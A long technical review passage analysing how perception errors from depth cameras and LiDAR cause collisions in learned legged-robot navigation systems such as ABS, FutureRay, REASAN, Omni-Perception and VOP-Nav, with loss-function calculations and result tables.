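Test error rose by 5% without augmentation (the flips, erasing, blur and noise) and by 9% without pretraining (starting from a network that had already learned from other images). ResNet-34, a deeper version of the same network, was the most accurate, but He and colleagues chose ResNet-18 because a fast robot needs frequent updates.

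These differences are small, and the test images were simulated. Augmentation is meant to help with real images, so this test cannot show whether it does. The benefit on a real camera may be much larger than the 5% measured here, or almost zero.

With natural logarithms, the test error would also be 0.0324 if 93% of the rays were exact and 7% were wrong by a factor of two, an average of three bad rays in every four images.

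The network's errors are also larger than the noise used in the policy's training. That noise shifted the logarithm of each distance by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, with a root-mean-square size of 0.12. The network's root-mean-square error on the simulated test images is 0.18, about one and a half times as large, and its error on real images is probably larger still.

### Real runs and one collision in a dim corridor

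The three real test sites were a dim, narrow corridor, a hall with furniture, and an outdoor playground with few obstacles. The full system, including a safety shield that hands control to a second policy when a collision seems likely, succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each site. The main policy ran faster without the shield but collided more often.

The single collision in ten corridor runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 39%, so it is more useful for investigating why the robot collided than for estimating how often it would.

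He and colleagues attribute the failure to the ray-prediction network, but that network receives only depth, and a table leg 1 m away has the same depth in the dark as in daylight. Dim light could therefore have caused the failure only by changing the depth image.

The robot's ZED Mini is a passive stereo camera, which projects no light of its own. According to *Does the ZED work in low-light environments?*, a help page from the camera's maker, Stereolabs, depth accuracy falls in dim light and the camera cannot measure depth at all in complete darkness. The failure therefore probably began in the sensor. The network may still have contributed, for instance if the depth image showed the object in a distorted form that a better network would have recognised.

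Hole filling could have made matters worse. He and colleagues cite the camera's fill mode for this step. According to Stereolabs' *Depth Settings*, fill mode gives every pixel a depth but can change the distances of objects. Stereolabs recommends it for mixed reality and visual effects. For navigation and obstacle detection, the company recommends the standard mode, which leaves holes in the image and marks each as hidden or unreliable, too close, or too far away.

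Suppose the camera finds no reliable match on a dark box 1 m away, but measures the wall on either side of it at 4 m. Standard mode would leave a hole in the shape of the box. If fill mode extends the surrounding depths across that hole, the depth image will show an unbroken wall at 4 m, and even a perfect network would predict free space where the box is. Filling the hole would remove the warning that depth data was missing. This is an inference from how the camera works, and there is no direct evidence that it happened in the corridor.

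Hole filling is also a poor match for the training. Random erasing trains the network to handle patches that have no depth, but hole filling replaces those patches with plausible depths that the network would treat as measurements.

Missing depth is too common indoors for a robot to ignore every hole in the depth image. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab, 2026) describes time-of-flight camera recordings from a corridor with polished floors and glass. On average, 45% of the pixels had no valid depth, rising to 78% in the worst stretch.

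They filled the gaps with depths that a large network estimated from the colour image, using the camera's remaining valid pixels to convert the estimates to metres. This gave the robot's map 55% more occupied cells than a laser scanner alone. Some of the added obstacles were real, but in an audit of the cells missing from the laser-based map, about half were phantom obstacles in free space. Filling from a colour image can therefore recover objects that the depth camera missed, but it also causes more false-unsafe errors. Filling from neighbouring depths adds no new information about what is in the hole.

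Another option is to track which depths are doubtful. Stereolabs' newer *depth settings* documentation describes a confidence map with a score for each pixel from 0 (reliable) to 100 (unreliable), and a setting that removes depths in areas with little texture. A range-prediction network could take this map as a second input, but its training images would need realistic confidence maps too.

### The rule that stopped the trembling near walls

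He and colleagues call their remedy for the trembling, a policy-level failure, illusion randomisation. It applies to any ray that reaches more than 0.3 m beyond the goal's distance from the robot:

if r > d_goal + 0.3 m, replace r with a random value between d_goal + 0.3 m and r

For example, if the goal is 3 m away and a ray is 6 m long, the policy receives a random distance between 3.3 m and 6 m. This trains the policy to treat strange patterns of distances beyond the goal as harmless.

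The rule never places an illusory obstacle nearer than the goal, which limits what the policy can learn from these illusions. In a corridor 2 m wide with the goal 5 m ahead, the outermost rays hit the side walls at 1.4 m, but illusions cannot produce such a reading until the robot is within 1.1 m of its goal. The real runs in the corridor suggest that the policy coped with side walls anyway, perhaps because it had learned to pass large cylinders at similar distances.

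### Forecasting distances half a second ahead

Zang and colleagues extended the ABS design to moving obstacles with FutureRay, which also reads the depth image with a ResNet-18. Another network then takes the last five lists of 90 distances, recorded over 0.2 s, and the robot's own motion. It forecasts the 90 distances every 0.05 s for the next half second and estimates the risk that an obstacle will come within 1.65 m during that time.

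The forecasting network's loss treats errors very unequally. Each error has a basic weight of 1, and four conditions multiply it:

- by 3 if the forecast is for one of the first three moments;
- by 2 if the ray is one of the ten in the middle;
- by 6 if the true distance is below 0.85 m;
- by 3 if the true distance is below 1.2 m and the forecast is too long.

| Error in the forecast | Relative weight |
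|---|---|
| Wall at 4 m, to one side, 0.5 s ahead | 1 |
| Leg at 1.0 m, straight ahead, 0.1 s ahead, forecast too short | 6 |
| The same leg, forecast too long | 18 |
| Leg at 0.8 m, straight ahead, 0.1 s ahead, forecast too short | 36 |
| The same leg, forecast too long | 108 |

An example shows how this changes the network's behaviour when the input is ambiguous. Suppose there is a leg at 0.8 m with probability p, and otherwise a wall at 4 m. For errors larger than 10 cm, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the error. Leaving out the factors that apply in both cases, the expected loss of a forecast r between the two distances is about

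18p (r − 0.8) + (1 − p)(4 − r)

If p is greater than 1/19 (about 5%), this is smallest at r = 0.8 m, so the network should report the leg. With the squared logarithmic error used in ABS, the best output at p = 10% would be 3.4 m.

FutureRay's extra penalty on overestimates shrinks quickly with distance. By the same calculation, the network should report a leg at 1.0 m only if its probability is above 25%, and one at 1.3 m only if it is above 50%. Other terms in the loss compare the shortest forecast distance with the shortest true distance on the left, in the centre, on the right and over the whole view. These terms also penalise overestimates more than underestimates.

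This weighting does not apply to the ResNet-18 that reads the depth image, which Zang and colleagues trained with the ordinary squared error on logarithms. If the ResNet-18 misses a table leg in all five recent images, the forecasting network receives five lists without the leg, and a cautious loss cannot recover it. If the leg is missing from only one or two lists, the forecast may still include it, which is an advantage over using a single image.

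### How well FutureRay works

On 10,200 simulated validation samples, the forecasts were wrong by 0.225 m on average, and by 0.157 m over the first three moments. Both averages are larger than the 0.12 m safety margin the planner keeps around the robot's body. Many of the errors probably occur on distant surfaces, where 0.157 m matters little, but an average doesn't show where the errors occur.

A more direct measure is how often the forecasts predicted close encounters, which Zang and colleagues defined as an obstacle coming within 0.8 m in the central directions, or within about 0.54 m in any direction, during the next half second. The forecasts detected 92.9% of these encounters, missing about one in 14, and gave a false alarm in 1.2% of the other cases. Zang and colleagues do not report a separate error for the network that processes the depth images, so it is unclear how many of the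 misses came from that network's errors.

They then compared three versions of the robot in 60 simulated scenes. All three used the same range-prediction network, planner and walking policy. The first used FutureRay's forecasts. The second assumed that the current distances would not change. The third used a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, to extend the recent motion of surfaces into the future.

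| Method | Routes completed | Runs with a collision | Average closest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureRay | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | 1 | 0.53 m |
| Current distances repeated | 45 of 60 (75.0%) | 12 | 0.33 m |
| Kalman filter | 48 of 60 (80.0%) | 7 | 0.46 m |

This is good evidence that forecasting helps, since the comparison changed little else. It doesn't show that the underlying range predictions are accurate, because all three versions shared them. The advantage depended on the kind of scene. FutureRay and the Kalman filter both completed every route in the 20 scenes with the fastest obstacles. In the 20 static scenes, FutureRay completed 18, while two of the other published methods that Zang and colleagues adapted to the robot completed all 20.

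The test scenes were new, but their layouts and obstacle movements came from the same procedures as those in the training scenes. The results therefore measure performance close to the training distribution. Zang and colleagues also used only one random seed for the simulator.

The results from the real robot are only descriptions, with no success rates or distance errors. The robot walked around foam obstacles and avoided soft objects that crossed its path, often starting to turn while they were still approaching. Its ZED camera is from the same family as the ABS robot's, so it probably has the same weakness in dim light. The trials did not include dim light, thin furniture legs or glass.

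## What do networks that read laser scans miss?

A LiDAR works in the dark and covers the full circle around the robot, so predicting ranges from laser scans avoids two weaknesses of the camera-based ABS design. But a laser scan usually contains far fewer measurements than a depth image. Most failures researchers have recorded involve low, thin or overhead objects.

*RangeNav* (2026) compares a policy that uses LiDAR with one that uses a forward-facing depth camera. The LiDAR policy succeeded more often in five of eight environments, partly because it had data on the space beside the robot. The depth policy did better on stairs and in an environment called Cable, perhaps because sparse beams miss thin and low obstacles.

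### From laser points to 180 distances

REASAN, the system of Yuan and colleagues, runs on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a single Livox Mid-360 LiDAR. Its range-prediction network, which they call an exteroceptive estimator, works in five steps:

1. The software sorts the points of each frame into cells 2° wide and 2° high and keeps only the nearest point in each. This gives a grid of 30 rows and 180 columns.
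2. A small convolutional network condenses each column of 30 distances into 16 numbers. It does this for each of the last 15 frames.
3. Another small network converts the robot's tilt and rate of turn at each frame into 16 more numbers, which the software attaches to every column.
4. A Transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to combine, merges the 15 frames.
5. A 1D U-Net, which first shrinks the circle of directions to capture broad shapes and then restores the detail, outputs 180 ray distances, one every 2°.

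Keeping the nearest point in each cell preserves thin objects. If one beam in a cell hits a chair leg at 2 m and four hit the wall at 4 m, the cell stores 2 m, whereas averaging would give 3.6 m. However, a single stray point in front of the wall also sets the distance for its cell, which can cause a false-unsafe error.

As in ABS, the leg can fall between REASAN's output rays, though these are much closer together. The 180 horizontal rays are 5.2 cm apart at 1.5 m, so even a correct output omits a leg 3 cm thick in 43% of positions.

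### Why the network reads 15 frames

A single LiDAR frame leaves many cells empty. According to *SEA-Nav* (2026), the Go2's built-in L1 LiDAR returns about 1,000 points per frame. If those points were scattered at random over REASAN's 5,400 cells, one frame would fill 17% of the cells, five frames would fill 60% and 15 frames would fill 94%.

This calculation assumes that the beams point in new directions each time. The Mid-360 does have a non-repetitive scan pattern, so a leg that it misses in one frame may appear in the next. If the beams were fixed, earlier frames would add nothing while the robot stood still. Several frames are also needed to show how an obstacle is moving.

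Old points are in the wrong place if the robot has moved since the scan. Yuan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *JEPLO*, warn that merging scans without correcting for motion can severely distort shapes. They describe the same group's next system, which receives about 20 scans per second from the same type of LiDAR. At that rate, 15 frames span 0.7 s, during which a robot turning at 90° per second rotates 63° and a stationary obstacle shifts by about 31 columns. REASAN's network receives the frames separately, along with the rate of turn, and can learn the correction. It does not receive the walking speed, so it has to infer forward motion from the changing distances.

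When a laser scan has no points in some direction, the value that the software fills in can hide an obstacle. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot whose software reduces the LiDAR points near one horizontal plane to 40 distances. The software fills in the maximum range for any direction with no points, which is a false-safe error if the beams have missed an obstacle there. The robot had no collisions in 15 indoor runs, but its obstacles were people and brick structures, which a beam is much less likely to miss than a chair leg.

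In *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead mark each empty cell with −1, a value no real distance can have, so the policy can learn to treat missing data differently from free space.

### A loss that prefers short distances

REASAN's training loss compares a predicted distance r̂ with the true distance r:

loss = w × H(r̂, r) + n

where w = 2 if r̂ > r, and w = 1 otherwise

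n = 0.05 × max(0, r̂ − r + 0.1) if r < 0.5, and n = 0 otherwise

H is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The weight w doubles the penalty for overestimates, and n adds a penalty for nearby obstacles.

What counts as nearby depends on the units. Yuan and colleagues cap both distances at 3 m and normalise them before computing the loss. If the 0.5 is in metres, the extra term covers obstacles within 0.5 m. If it applies to distances already divided by 3 m, the term covers obstacles within 1.5 m, and the 0.1 means 30 cm. The table uses the second reading and takes H as half the squared error, its usual form for errors this small.

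| True distance | Loss if 0.3 m too long | Loss if exact | Loss if 0.3 m too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 m | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The loss for an overestimate is twice that for an equal underestimate at 2 m and four times at 0.4 m. At 0.4 m, the loss is lowest when the output is 15 cm too short, and an exact output has the same loss as one that is 30 cm too short. Some underestimation is intentional, but it makes narrow gaps look narrower. In the middle of an 80 cm doorway, the output with the lowest loss would be 25 cm on each side instead of 40 cm.

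REASAN's loss favours short distances less strongly when it is uncertain whether there is an obstacle at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a leg at 1.8 m and otherwise nothing within 3 m. The ordinary loss is lowest when the network predicts 2.88 m, and REASAN's when it predicts 2.78 m, so both favour a distance almost as long as if there were no leg. FutureRay's forecasting loss is much stricter at close range.

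### How much the loss helps

Yuan and colleagues tested the network in a simulated scene where the robot had to hold its position while two to four obstacles moved along paths that crossed it. They compared the full design with three variants.

| Version | Success | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 65.8% | 1.3 ms |
| Ordinary Huber loss | 27.9% | 1.3 ms |
| Convolutional GRU instead of the Transformer | 64.4% | 4.7 ms |
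| Plain GRU and a simple network instead of the Transformer and U-Net | 24.6% | 0.8 ms |

A GRU reads frames one after another and keeps a running memory. The convolutional version preserves the arrangement of directions around the robot, and it did about as well as the Transformer. Preserving that arrangement therefore seems to matter more than the choice between a Transformer and a GRU. The Transformer's main advantage is speed.

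The first two rows differ only in the loss, so they are good evidence that penalising overestimates prevents collisions. The effect is larger than the modest shift in the leg example suggests. One likely reason is that the obstacles in this test come very close to the robot, where the extra term applies and even a slight overestimate of the distance delays the robot's escape.

Even with the better loss, about a third of the runs failed. No comparison run gave the policy exact distances, so it is unclear how many failures came from the range-prediction network and how many from the policy. The group's other simulated tests, with sparse obstacles, dense obstacles and mazes, supplied simulated ray distances directly, so they did not test the network.

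Wu and colleagues tested REASAN in five of their own simulated environments, where it succeeded in 43% to 86% of runs. In an office layout with 30 blocks and eight moving obstacles, it succeeded in 64% of runs and collided in 33%. Wu and colleagues developed a competing system, and their results do not separate perception errors from policy errors, but the results are a useful check on the original ones.

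### Real trials without a collision

Yuan and colleagues tested the real robot in a 40 m² area, with its speed limited to 2 m/s. The robot crossed the area ten times among static obstacles, ten times with a person who might suddenly block the way, and ten times with a dead end at one side and a person moving unpredictably nearby. In another test, the robot had no destination and relied only on its avoidance reactions while a person herded it back and forth for five rounds. These tests lasted 13 minutes and 40 seconds in total, without a collision. Two robots then shared a similar area for 93 seconds, also without touching anything.

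If the 30 crossings count as independent runs, zero collisions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 10% per crossing. All the crossings took place in one test area, so they provide little evidence about other rooms. Yuan and colleagues' project page lists more demonstrations, including one in low light, but gives no counts.

### A low obstacle, a hanging box and people

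The smallest obstacles in the network's training data measured 0.5 m, but the real robot avoided obstacles as low as 0.34 m. It did not avoid one of 0.3 m, which the LiDAR could not detect from its position above the robot's head. This was a sensor-level failure, because the scan contained no points on the obstacle for the network to interpret. In this case, the sensor's blind spot mattered more than the limits of the training data.

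Many things in a furnished room, such as wastebaskets, toys and the bases of office chairs, are no taller than 0.3 m. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a LiDAR closer to the ground and retraining only the range-prediction network. The group mounted the same type of LiDAR upside down on the JEPLO robot to observe the terrain, but that system uses only a 120° forward-facing sector, so it has no laser data on what is behind the robot.

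The cause of the second failure is harder to identify. A small box hanging from a long rod approached quickly from behind and above, and the robot fell over. Yuan and colleagues explain that the simulation contained no small overhanging obstacles and that LiDAR senses fast motion poorly. They conclude that the safety-shield policy, which adjusts velocity commands to avoid collisions, received out-of-distribution inputs.

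That policy receives its information about obstacles as 180 distances, so the unusual input must have come through the range-prediction network. All three levels are possible:

- If the LiDAR recorded too few points on the fast-moving box, the failure began in the sensor.
- If the points were adequate but the network turned them into wrong distances, it was a network-level failure.
- If the distances were right and the policy responded to their sudden change with a movement that tipped the robot over, it was a policy-level failure.

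The second seems the most likely starting point, because the network had never been trained on overhanging objects. A horizontal distance also cannot show that an object is above the robot, so even a perfect list would either omit the box or show it as an obstacle on the floor. Settling the question would require the scans and distances recorded at that moment.

The training data had no people in it either, but the robot avoided them reliably because the network predicts distances, and a standing person is an upright shape of ordinary size, much like the obstacles in the simulator.

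### Feeding laser points directly to the policy

*Omni-Perception* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the list of distances. One system, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, takes the last ten frames of LiDAR points, the robot's body state and a velocity command, and outputs target angles for the 12 joints.

The perception part splits the points by vertical angle into a near group and a far group. It selects near points that are spread as widely as possible, and a GRU summarises them in 187 numbers. It thins out the far points by averaging them, and a second GRU summarises those in 64 numbers. During training, the near branch also learns from the true height of the terrain, but the 64 numbers for distant objects have no such target.

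Wang and colleagues built their own LiDAR simulator for training. It replays beam directions recorded from real devices, including the non-repetitive pattern of the Mid-360, and blocks beams that would hit the robot's own body. They compared a simulated scan with a real one by eye and found them similar.

To measure how much the beam pattern matters, Liu and colleagues trained a Go2 to cross gaps, steps and hurdles, once with recorded beam directions and once with a uniform pattern. Average success in simulation was 93% with either pattern. The real robot succeeded in 43 of 60 runs with the recorded pattern but only 16 of 60 with the uniform one. These were terrain tests, but they show that a policy can depend on the beam pattern in ways that tests with the same simulated scanner would not reveal.

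The simulator's noise settings are less realistic. Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the points with random distances between 0 and 0.3 and added 10% noise to the measured distances. Training on false short readings prepares the policy for phantom obstacles. Glass and dark furniture cause the opposite error, in which the obstacle's points are missing or too far away. The randomisation hardly imitates this.

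They tested the real robot 30 times with each type of obstacle and compared it with the avoidance system that Unitree supplies.

| Obstacle | Omni-Perception | Unitree's system |
|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Aerial obstacles | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Small obstacles | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Moving people | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The results for aerial obstacles and people are a clear improvement. The five failures with small obstacles could be partly chance, but they fit a weakness that Wang and colleagues describe. They say that averaging the distant points destroys the features of very small objects, such as a thin rod. This is a false-safe error at the network level, since the LiDAR may well have recorded points on the rod. Training the policy for longer would not help, because the averaging is a fixed step that removes the information before it reaches the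 policy.

Dense grass caused the opposite error. In a narrow passage, the robot reacted to grass on its left as a dangerous obstacle, moved into the grass on the other side, and then seemed to be surrounded by danger. The laser points came from real grass, but the robot could have walked through it. Because perception and control form one trained system, it is hard to tell whether the perception part misjudged the grass or the control part overreacted.

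In their simulations with six moving obstacles, the full system reached the end of the course in 77% of runs and had collisions in 57%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least a third of the runs must have counted as successes despite a collision. The success rate therefore cannot be compared with REASAN's.

### Explicit distances or direct input?

An explicit list of distances helps engineers investigate collisions and also makes a system easier to repair. Training REASAN's range-prediction network takes about 10 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 36 for all four of the system's networks. The policies can stay unchanged as long as the new network produces the same kind of list, as with the 11-ray output that Zang and colleagues kept in FutureRay. Changing the sensor in Omni-Perception would probably mean retraining the policy that moves the legs.

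REASAN's list of distances contains no heights, so its policies cannot distinguish a tabletop that the robot could walk under from a solid cabinet. Giving a policy the scan directly can preserve such details. The walking policy in *PointWalker* (2026) receives individual LiDAR points, so the bars of a metal grating stay separate instead of blending into one surface.

But a direct system also compresses its input. Omni-Perception reduces its points to 251 numbers, not many more than REASAN's 180 distances. Reinforcement learning largely determines what those numbers represent, and if thin rods are rare in training, preserving them adds little to the reward.

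Unordered points also seem hard to learn from. Liu and colleagues compared policies that received raw points with one that received a grid of nearest distances. On steps 45 cm high, the real robot succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with raw points, 2 of 20 with PointNet (a network designed for sets of points), and 11 of 20 with the grid. Only the grid version ignored points beyond 1.5 m, so ordering may not explain the whole difference. The grid policy had no explicit range-prediction step, though, which suggests that direct input can work well if the points are arranged by direction.

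The JEPLO experiments are evidence against making a network reconstruct the scene. In simulation, the robot had to climb a 50 cm box while random blobs hid parts of the LiDAR image. JEPLO, which learns by predicting its own internal summary of the next scan, succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 6% for a variant that learned to reconstruct a map of terrain heights. The group adapted that variant from another team's method, and climbing is a different task from avoiding furniture, so the result may not carry over to ray distances.

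The two designs can also be combined. Wu and colleagues first trained a policy on LiDAR distances and depth images alone. They then supplemented these inputs with the output of a perception network that predicts which velocities are safe in each direction. In the simulated office, success rose from 57% to 72% and collisions fell from 43% to 27%. In the other four environments, success rose by 0.4 to 5 percentage points. Each figure comes from one training run, and their final system's office results varied by about 6 points between runs, so the smallest gains could be chance.

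Because that prediction is explicit, they could measure its errors. In the office, 8.5% of the velocity range that the network marked as safe was unsafe, and in a dense simulated crowd the share was 24%. Omni-Perception gives no comparable figure for distant obstacles, because there are no correct values to compare its 64 numbers against.

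## How does clutter turn perception errors into collisions?

A wrong distance reading leads to a collision only if it changes the robot's motion when the robot has too little room to correct course. Most errors in an open hall are therefore harmless. In clutter, obstacles are close and often hidden, and the gaps between them leave little margin for error in either direction.

### The same error at 1 m and at 5 m

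The speed formula in Zang and colleagues' FutureRay planner, given in the first section, shows how much distance matters. It assumes that the robot takes 0.18 s to react and then brakes at a = 2 m/s². It subtracts 0.47 m from the measured distance, of which 0.35 m is for the robot's body and 0.12 m is a safety margin.

The formula allows a speed of 1.14 m/s when an obstacle is 1.0 m away, but 1.70 m/s if the network estimates the distance as 1.5 m. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.70 m/s and starts to react when the obstacle is actually 1.0 m away. It travels 0.31 m before the brakes act, which leaves 0.34 m between its body and the obstacle, and hits it at about 1.2 m/s.

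The table repeats this calculation for other distances, always with an overestimate of 0.5 m. The planner's top speed is 1.9 m/s.

| True distance | Correct speed | Speed with the error | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.84 m/s | 1.50 m/s | 1.23 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.14 m/s | 1.70 m/s | 1.23 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 1.60 m/s | 1.90 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.90 m/s | 1.90 m/s | stops in time |
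| 5.0 m | 1.90 m/s | 1.90 m/s | stops in time |

The first two rows have the same speed at contact. With a correct distance, the robot would stop with exactly the safety margin to spare. An overestimate e moves the stopping point forward by e, so the robot reaches the obstacle with e − 0.12 m of braking still to do:

speed at contact = √(2a(e − 0.12 m))

The margin therefore covers overestimates of up to 12 cm. In simulation, FutureRay's forecasts of the shortest distance in the central directions were off by 19 cm on average. An overestimate of that size at close range would cause a collision at about 0.5 m/s.

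The error is harmless at 5 m because the robot's top speed is 1.9 m/s. The formula would allow 3.9 m/s at the correct distance and 4.1 m/s at the wrong one, but the robot moves at 1.9 m/s in both cases. The formula reaches 1.9 m/s at 1.71 m, so overestimating the distance to anything farther away cannot make the robot faster. The robot also has time to correct the error, because it can still stop from 1.9 m/s when the obstacle is 1.6 m away, and it receives about 36 new sets of distances as it moves from 5 m to 1.6 m.

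The real planner has two safeguards that this example omits. It replaces the first forecast with the current distance if that is shorter. It then calculates a speed limit for each of the ten forecasts over the next half second and starts from the lower quartile of those limits. Neither safeguard helps if the depth network misses the obstacle completely. The lower quartile is roughly the third-lowest limit, so a short distance in only one or two forecasts has little effect on it.

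### Obstacles that come into view late

Each ray ends at the first obstacle, so even perfect distance readings don't show what is behind it. Suppose the robot passes a cabinet at 1.9 m/s and a chair behind the cabinet comes into view 1.0 m ahead. The robot hits the chair at 1.5 m/s even though every earlier distance was correct, just as it would if the chair had been visible all along and the network had missed it until then. To avoid such collisions, the robot would have to slow to 1.14 m/s at every corner that could hide something 1.0 m away.

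This kind of collision is hard to assign to one of the three levels. The sensor and the network both handled the cabinet correctly, and the policy had no information about the chair. But a policy can learn to slow down at blind corners, so a policy-level failure is the closest fit.

Clutter also gives a robot more chances to fail. If a network misses 1% of the obstacles that the robot passes closely, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss rises from 5% on a route past five obstacles to 26% on a route past 30.

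### Narrow gaps

In a narrow gap, a false-unsafe error of a few centimetres can stop the robot.

FutureRay's planner treats a straight path as clear if no predicted point lies within 0.47 m of its centre line, so it needs a gap 0.94 m wide for a body that it models as 0.70 m wide. When the robot is 55 cm from a gap 1.0 m wide, the post on each side is 74 cm from the robot's centre. If the network underestimates the distance to one post by just 5 cm, that post appears to be inside the path. If this happens in two of the first three forecasts, the planner may reduce the forward speed and favour a sidestep, which is little help with a post on either side.

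Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose a safety margin. The BARN Challenge (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) is an annual contest in which wheeled robots cross obstacle courses with only a few centimetres to spare. Xiao, Xu and colleagues describe the 2025 contest in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*. A team from the University of Virginia enlarged every obstacle on its robot's map to keep the robot clear of the real ones. The amount of padding was one of the team's most critical settings. The robot clipped corners when the padding was too small, but it could get stuck when the padding was too large because the map showed no way through.

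Padding narrows gaps in much the same way as REASAN's training loss, which favours underestimates.

### Dead ends

Obstacles close together can form a pocket that is open towards the robot and closed towards the goal. A robot whose policy only steers towards the goal and around obstacles can enter the pocket and get stuck there. "Agile But Safe" (He et al.) reports that its system, ABS, easily fails in such places, and suggests giving it a memory or a hint about the overall route.

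Yuan and colleagues tested REASAN's safety-shield policy in a simulated maze with a limit of 30 s per run. On its own, the policy reached the goal in 1.1% of runs and ran out of time in 97.5%. Adding their navigation policy, which was trained with rewards for following the shortest route through similar mazes, raised success to 95.2%. Success fell to 68.2% when moving obstacles periodically blocked the passages.

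The simulator supplied the distances in these failures, so perception errors did not cause them. But missing an obstacle can also lead a robot into a dead end. One course at the 2025 BARN Challenge had several routes through a dense group of boxes. On one route, the robot never observed the boxes that closed off a dead end, so its map showed it as open. This false-safe error did no harm until the robot later came to a narrow passage. Its planner then chose the supposed opening instead, and the robot got stuck while turning back.

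### How policies perform with exact distances

Simulated tests with exact distances show how much of the difficulty remains when perception is perfect. Yuan and colleagues compared several policies among widely and closely spaced obstacles, some of them moving. As in the mazes, the simulator supplied the distances, perhaps with a little random noise.

| Policy | Success, sparse | Success, dense | Ended early, dense | Out of time, dense |
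|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety shield | 90.5% | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Full REASAN system | 91.1% | 79.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Shield trained only with static obstacles | 79.3% | 65.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Cautious shield | 99.0% | 31.1% | 6.6% | 62.3% |
| Single policy for the whole task | 77.8% | 46.9% | 52.8% | 0.3% |

With the standard shield, the share of runs cut short by a failure such as a collision rose from 9.5% among sparse obstacles to 18.1% among dense ones. Better perception could not have prevented this increase, because the distances were already correct.

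The cautious shield had the best result among sparse obstacles and the worst among dense ones. Training rewarded it for following an avoidance velocity calculated from nearby obstacles, a method taken from Omni-Perception, and it learned to stay far from all obstacles. Dense scenes often left too little room for this, and most runs ended in a timeout. A developer who tested only in sparse scenes would therefore have chosen the policy least suited to a furnished room.

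He and colleagues tested ABS with eight cylinders in 22 m², which is 2.5 times as dense as the densest training scenes, where eight cylinders were spread over 55 m². They describe the test scenes as in distribution but much harder than most training scenes. Random placement can produce such a cluster, but the chance that all eight cylinders land in one particular 22 m² part of the training area is 0.4⁸, or about 1 in 1,500.

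| System | Success | Collision | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS with its safety shield | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| Main policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% |

The shield reduced collisions by 16 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 14 points, so the robot reached its goal only slightly more often. That gain is well within the variation between training runs.

These tests very likely used exact ray distances, although He and colleagues do not say so outright. They trained both the policy and the network that triggers the shield on exact distances, and added the ray-prediction network for use on the real robot.

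The losses therefore seem to come from the policy, although the list of distances itself may cause some of them. The 11 rays cover only the 90° in front of the robot, so even a list with no errors omits a cylinder beside the robot. He and colleagues also give no results for the same system at the training density, so the share of failures due to density is unknown.

### Comparing true and predicted safe speeds

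VOP-Nav (Wu et al., 2026) adds predicted safe speeds to a policy's LiDAR and depth-camera inputs. For a more direct comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of policy once with a perception network's output and once with the correct values from the simulator.

The network, VOP-Net, builds on the velocity obstacle, the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision with a given obstacle within a fixed time if the obstacle kept its current velocity. Suppose there is 2.2 m of free space between the robot and a person ahead, and the fixed time is 1 s. The robot can move forward at up to 2.2 m/s if the person is standing still, but only up to 1.2 m/s if the person is walking towards it at 1 m/s.

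VOP-Net receives the last five LiDAR frames, along with the differences between neighbouring directions, which mark obstacle edges, and between successive frames, which indicate motion. A small convolutional network with an attention step then outputs the lowest and highest safe speed in each of 360 directions. During training, the policy also loses reward for moving outside the predicted safe range.

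Unlike the losses for REASAN and FutureRay, VOP-Net's training loss does not favour caution. It combines the squared error with a term for the overlap between the predicted and true speed ranges, and the overlap term penalises overestimates slightly less than underestimates. If the safe range is 0 to 1 m/s, predicting an upper limit of 1.5 m/s adds 0.33 to that term, while 0.5 m/s adds 0.5.

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of error. The false-safe rate is the share of the predicted safe range that is actually unsafe. The false-unsafe rate is the share of the true safe range that the prediction leaves out. If the true limit in one direction is 1 m/s, a prediction of 1.5 m/s has a false-safe rate of 33%, and a prediction of 0.5 m/s has a false-unsafe rate of 50%.

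The policies were tested in the training scene and four new ones. The office had 30 static boxes and eight moving obstacles, and the forest had 20 trees and six moving obstacles. The square had 20 moving obstacles and no static ones. The slow scene had 12 boxes and eight slow-moving obstacles. The success and collision rates below are averages over eight training runs.

| Scene | Success, true speeds | Success, predicted speeds | Collisions, true speeds | Collisions, predicted speeds | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate |
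|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 79.6% | 77.5% | 14.2% | 19.6% | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| Forest | 95.2% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| Office | 79.7% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Square | 79.1% | 82.7% | 20.3% | 16.6% | 23.9% | 14.4% |
| Slow | 93.1% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 10.1% |

The gap was largest in the office, where using predicted speeds raised the collision rate by 8.6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to furniture that blocks the robot's view. The simulator calculated the true speeds from the positions of all obstacles, including those hidden from the robot. Part of the gap therefore reflects information missing from the LiDAR scans, which no network could have fully recovered.

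Even with true speeds, the robot collided in 15.0% of the office runs, which suggests that imperfect perception accounts for roughly a third of the collisions with predicted speeds. This share is approximate because each policy was trained on its own kind of input. A policy trained on predicted speeds can learn to allow for some of their errors, so the difference in collision rates probably understates the harm those errors would do to a policy trained only on exact values.

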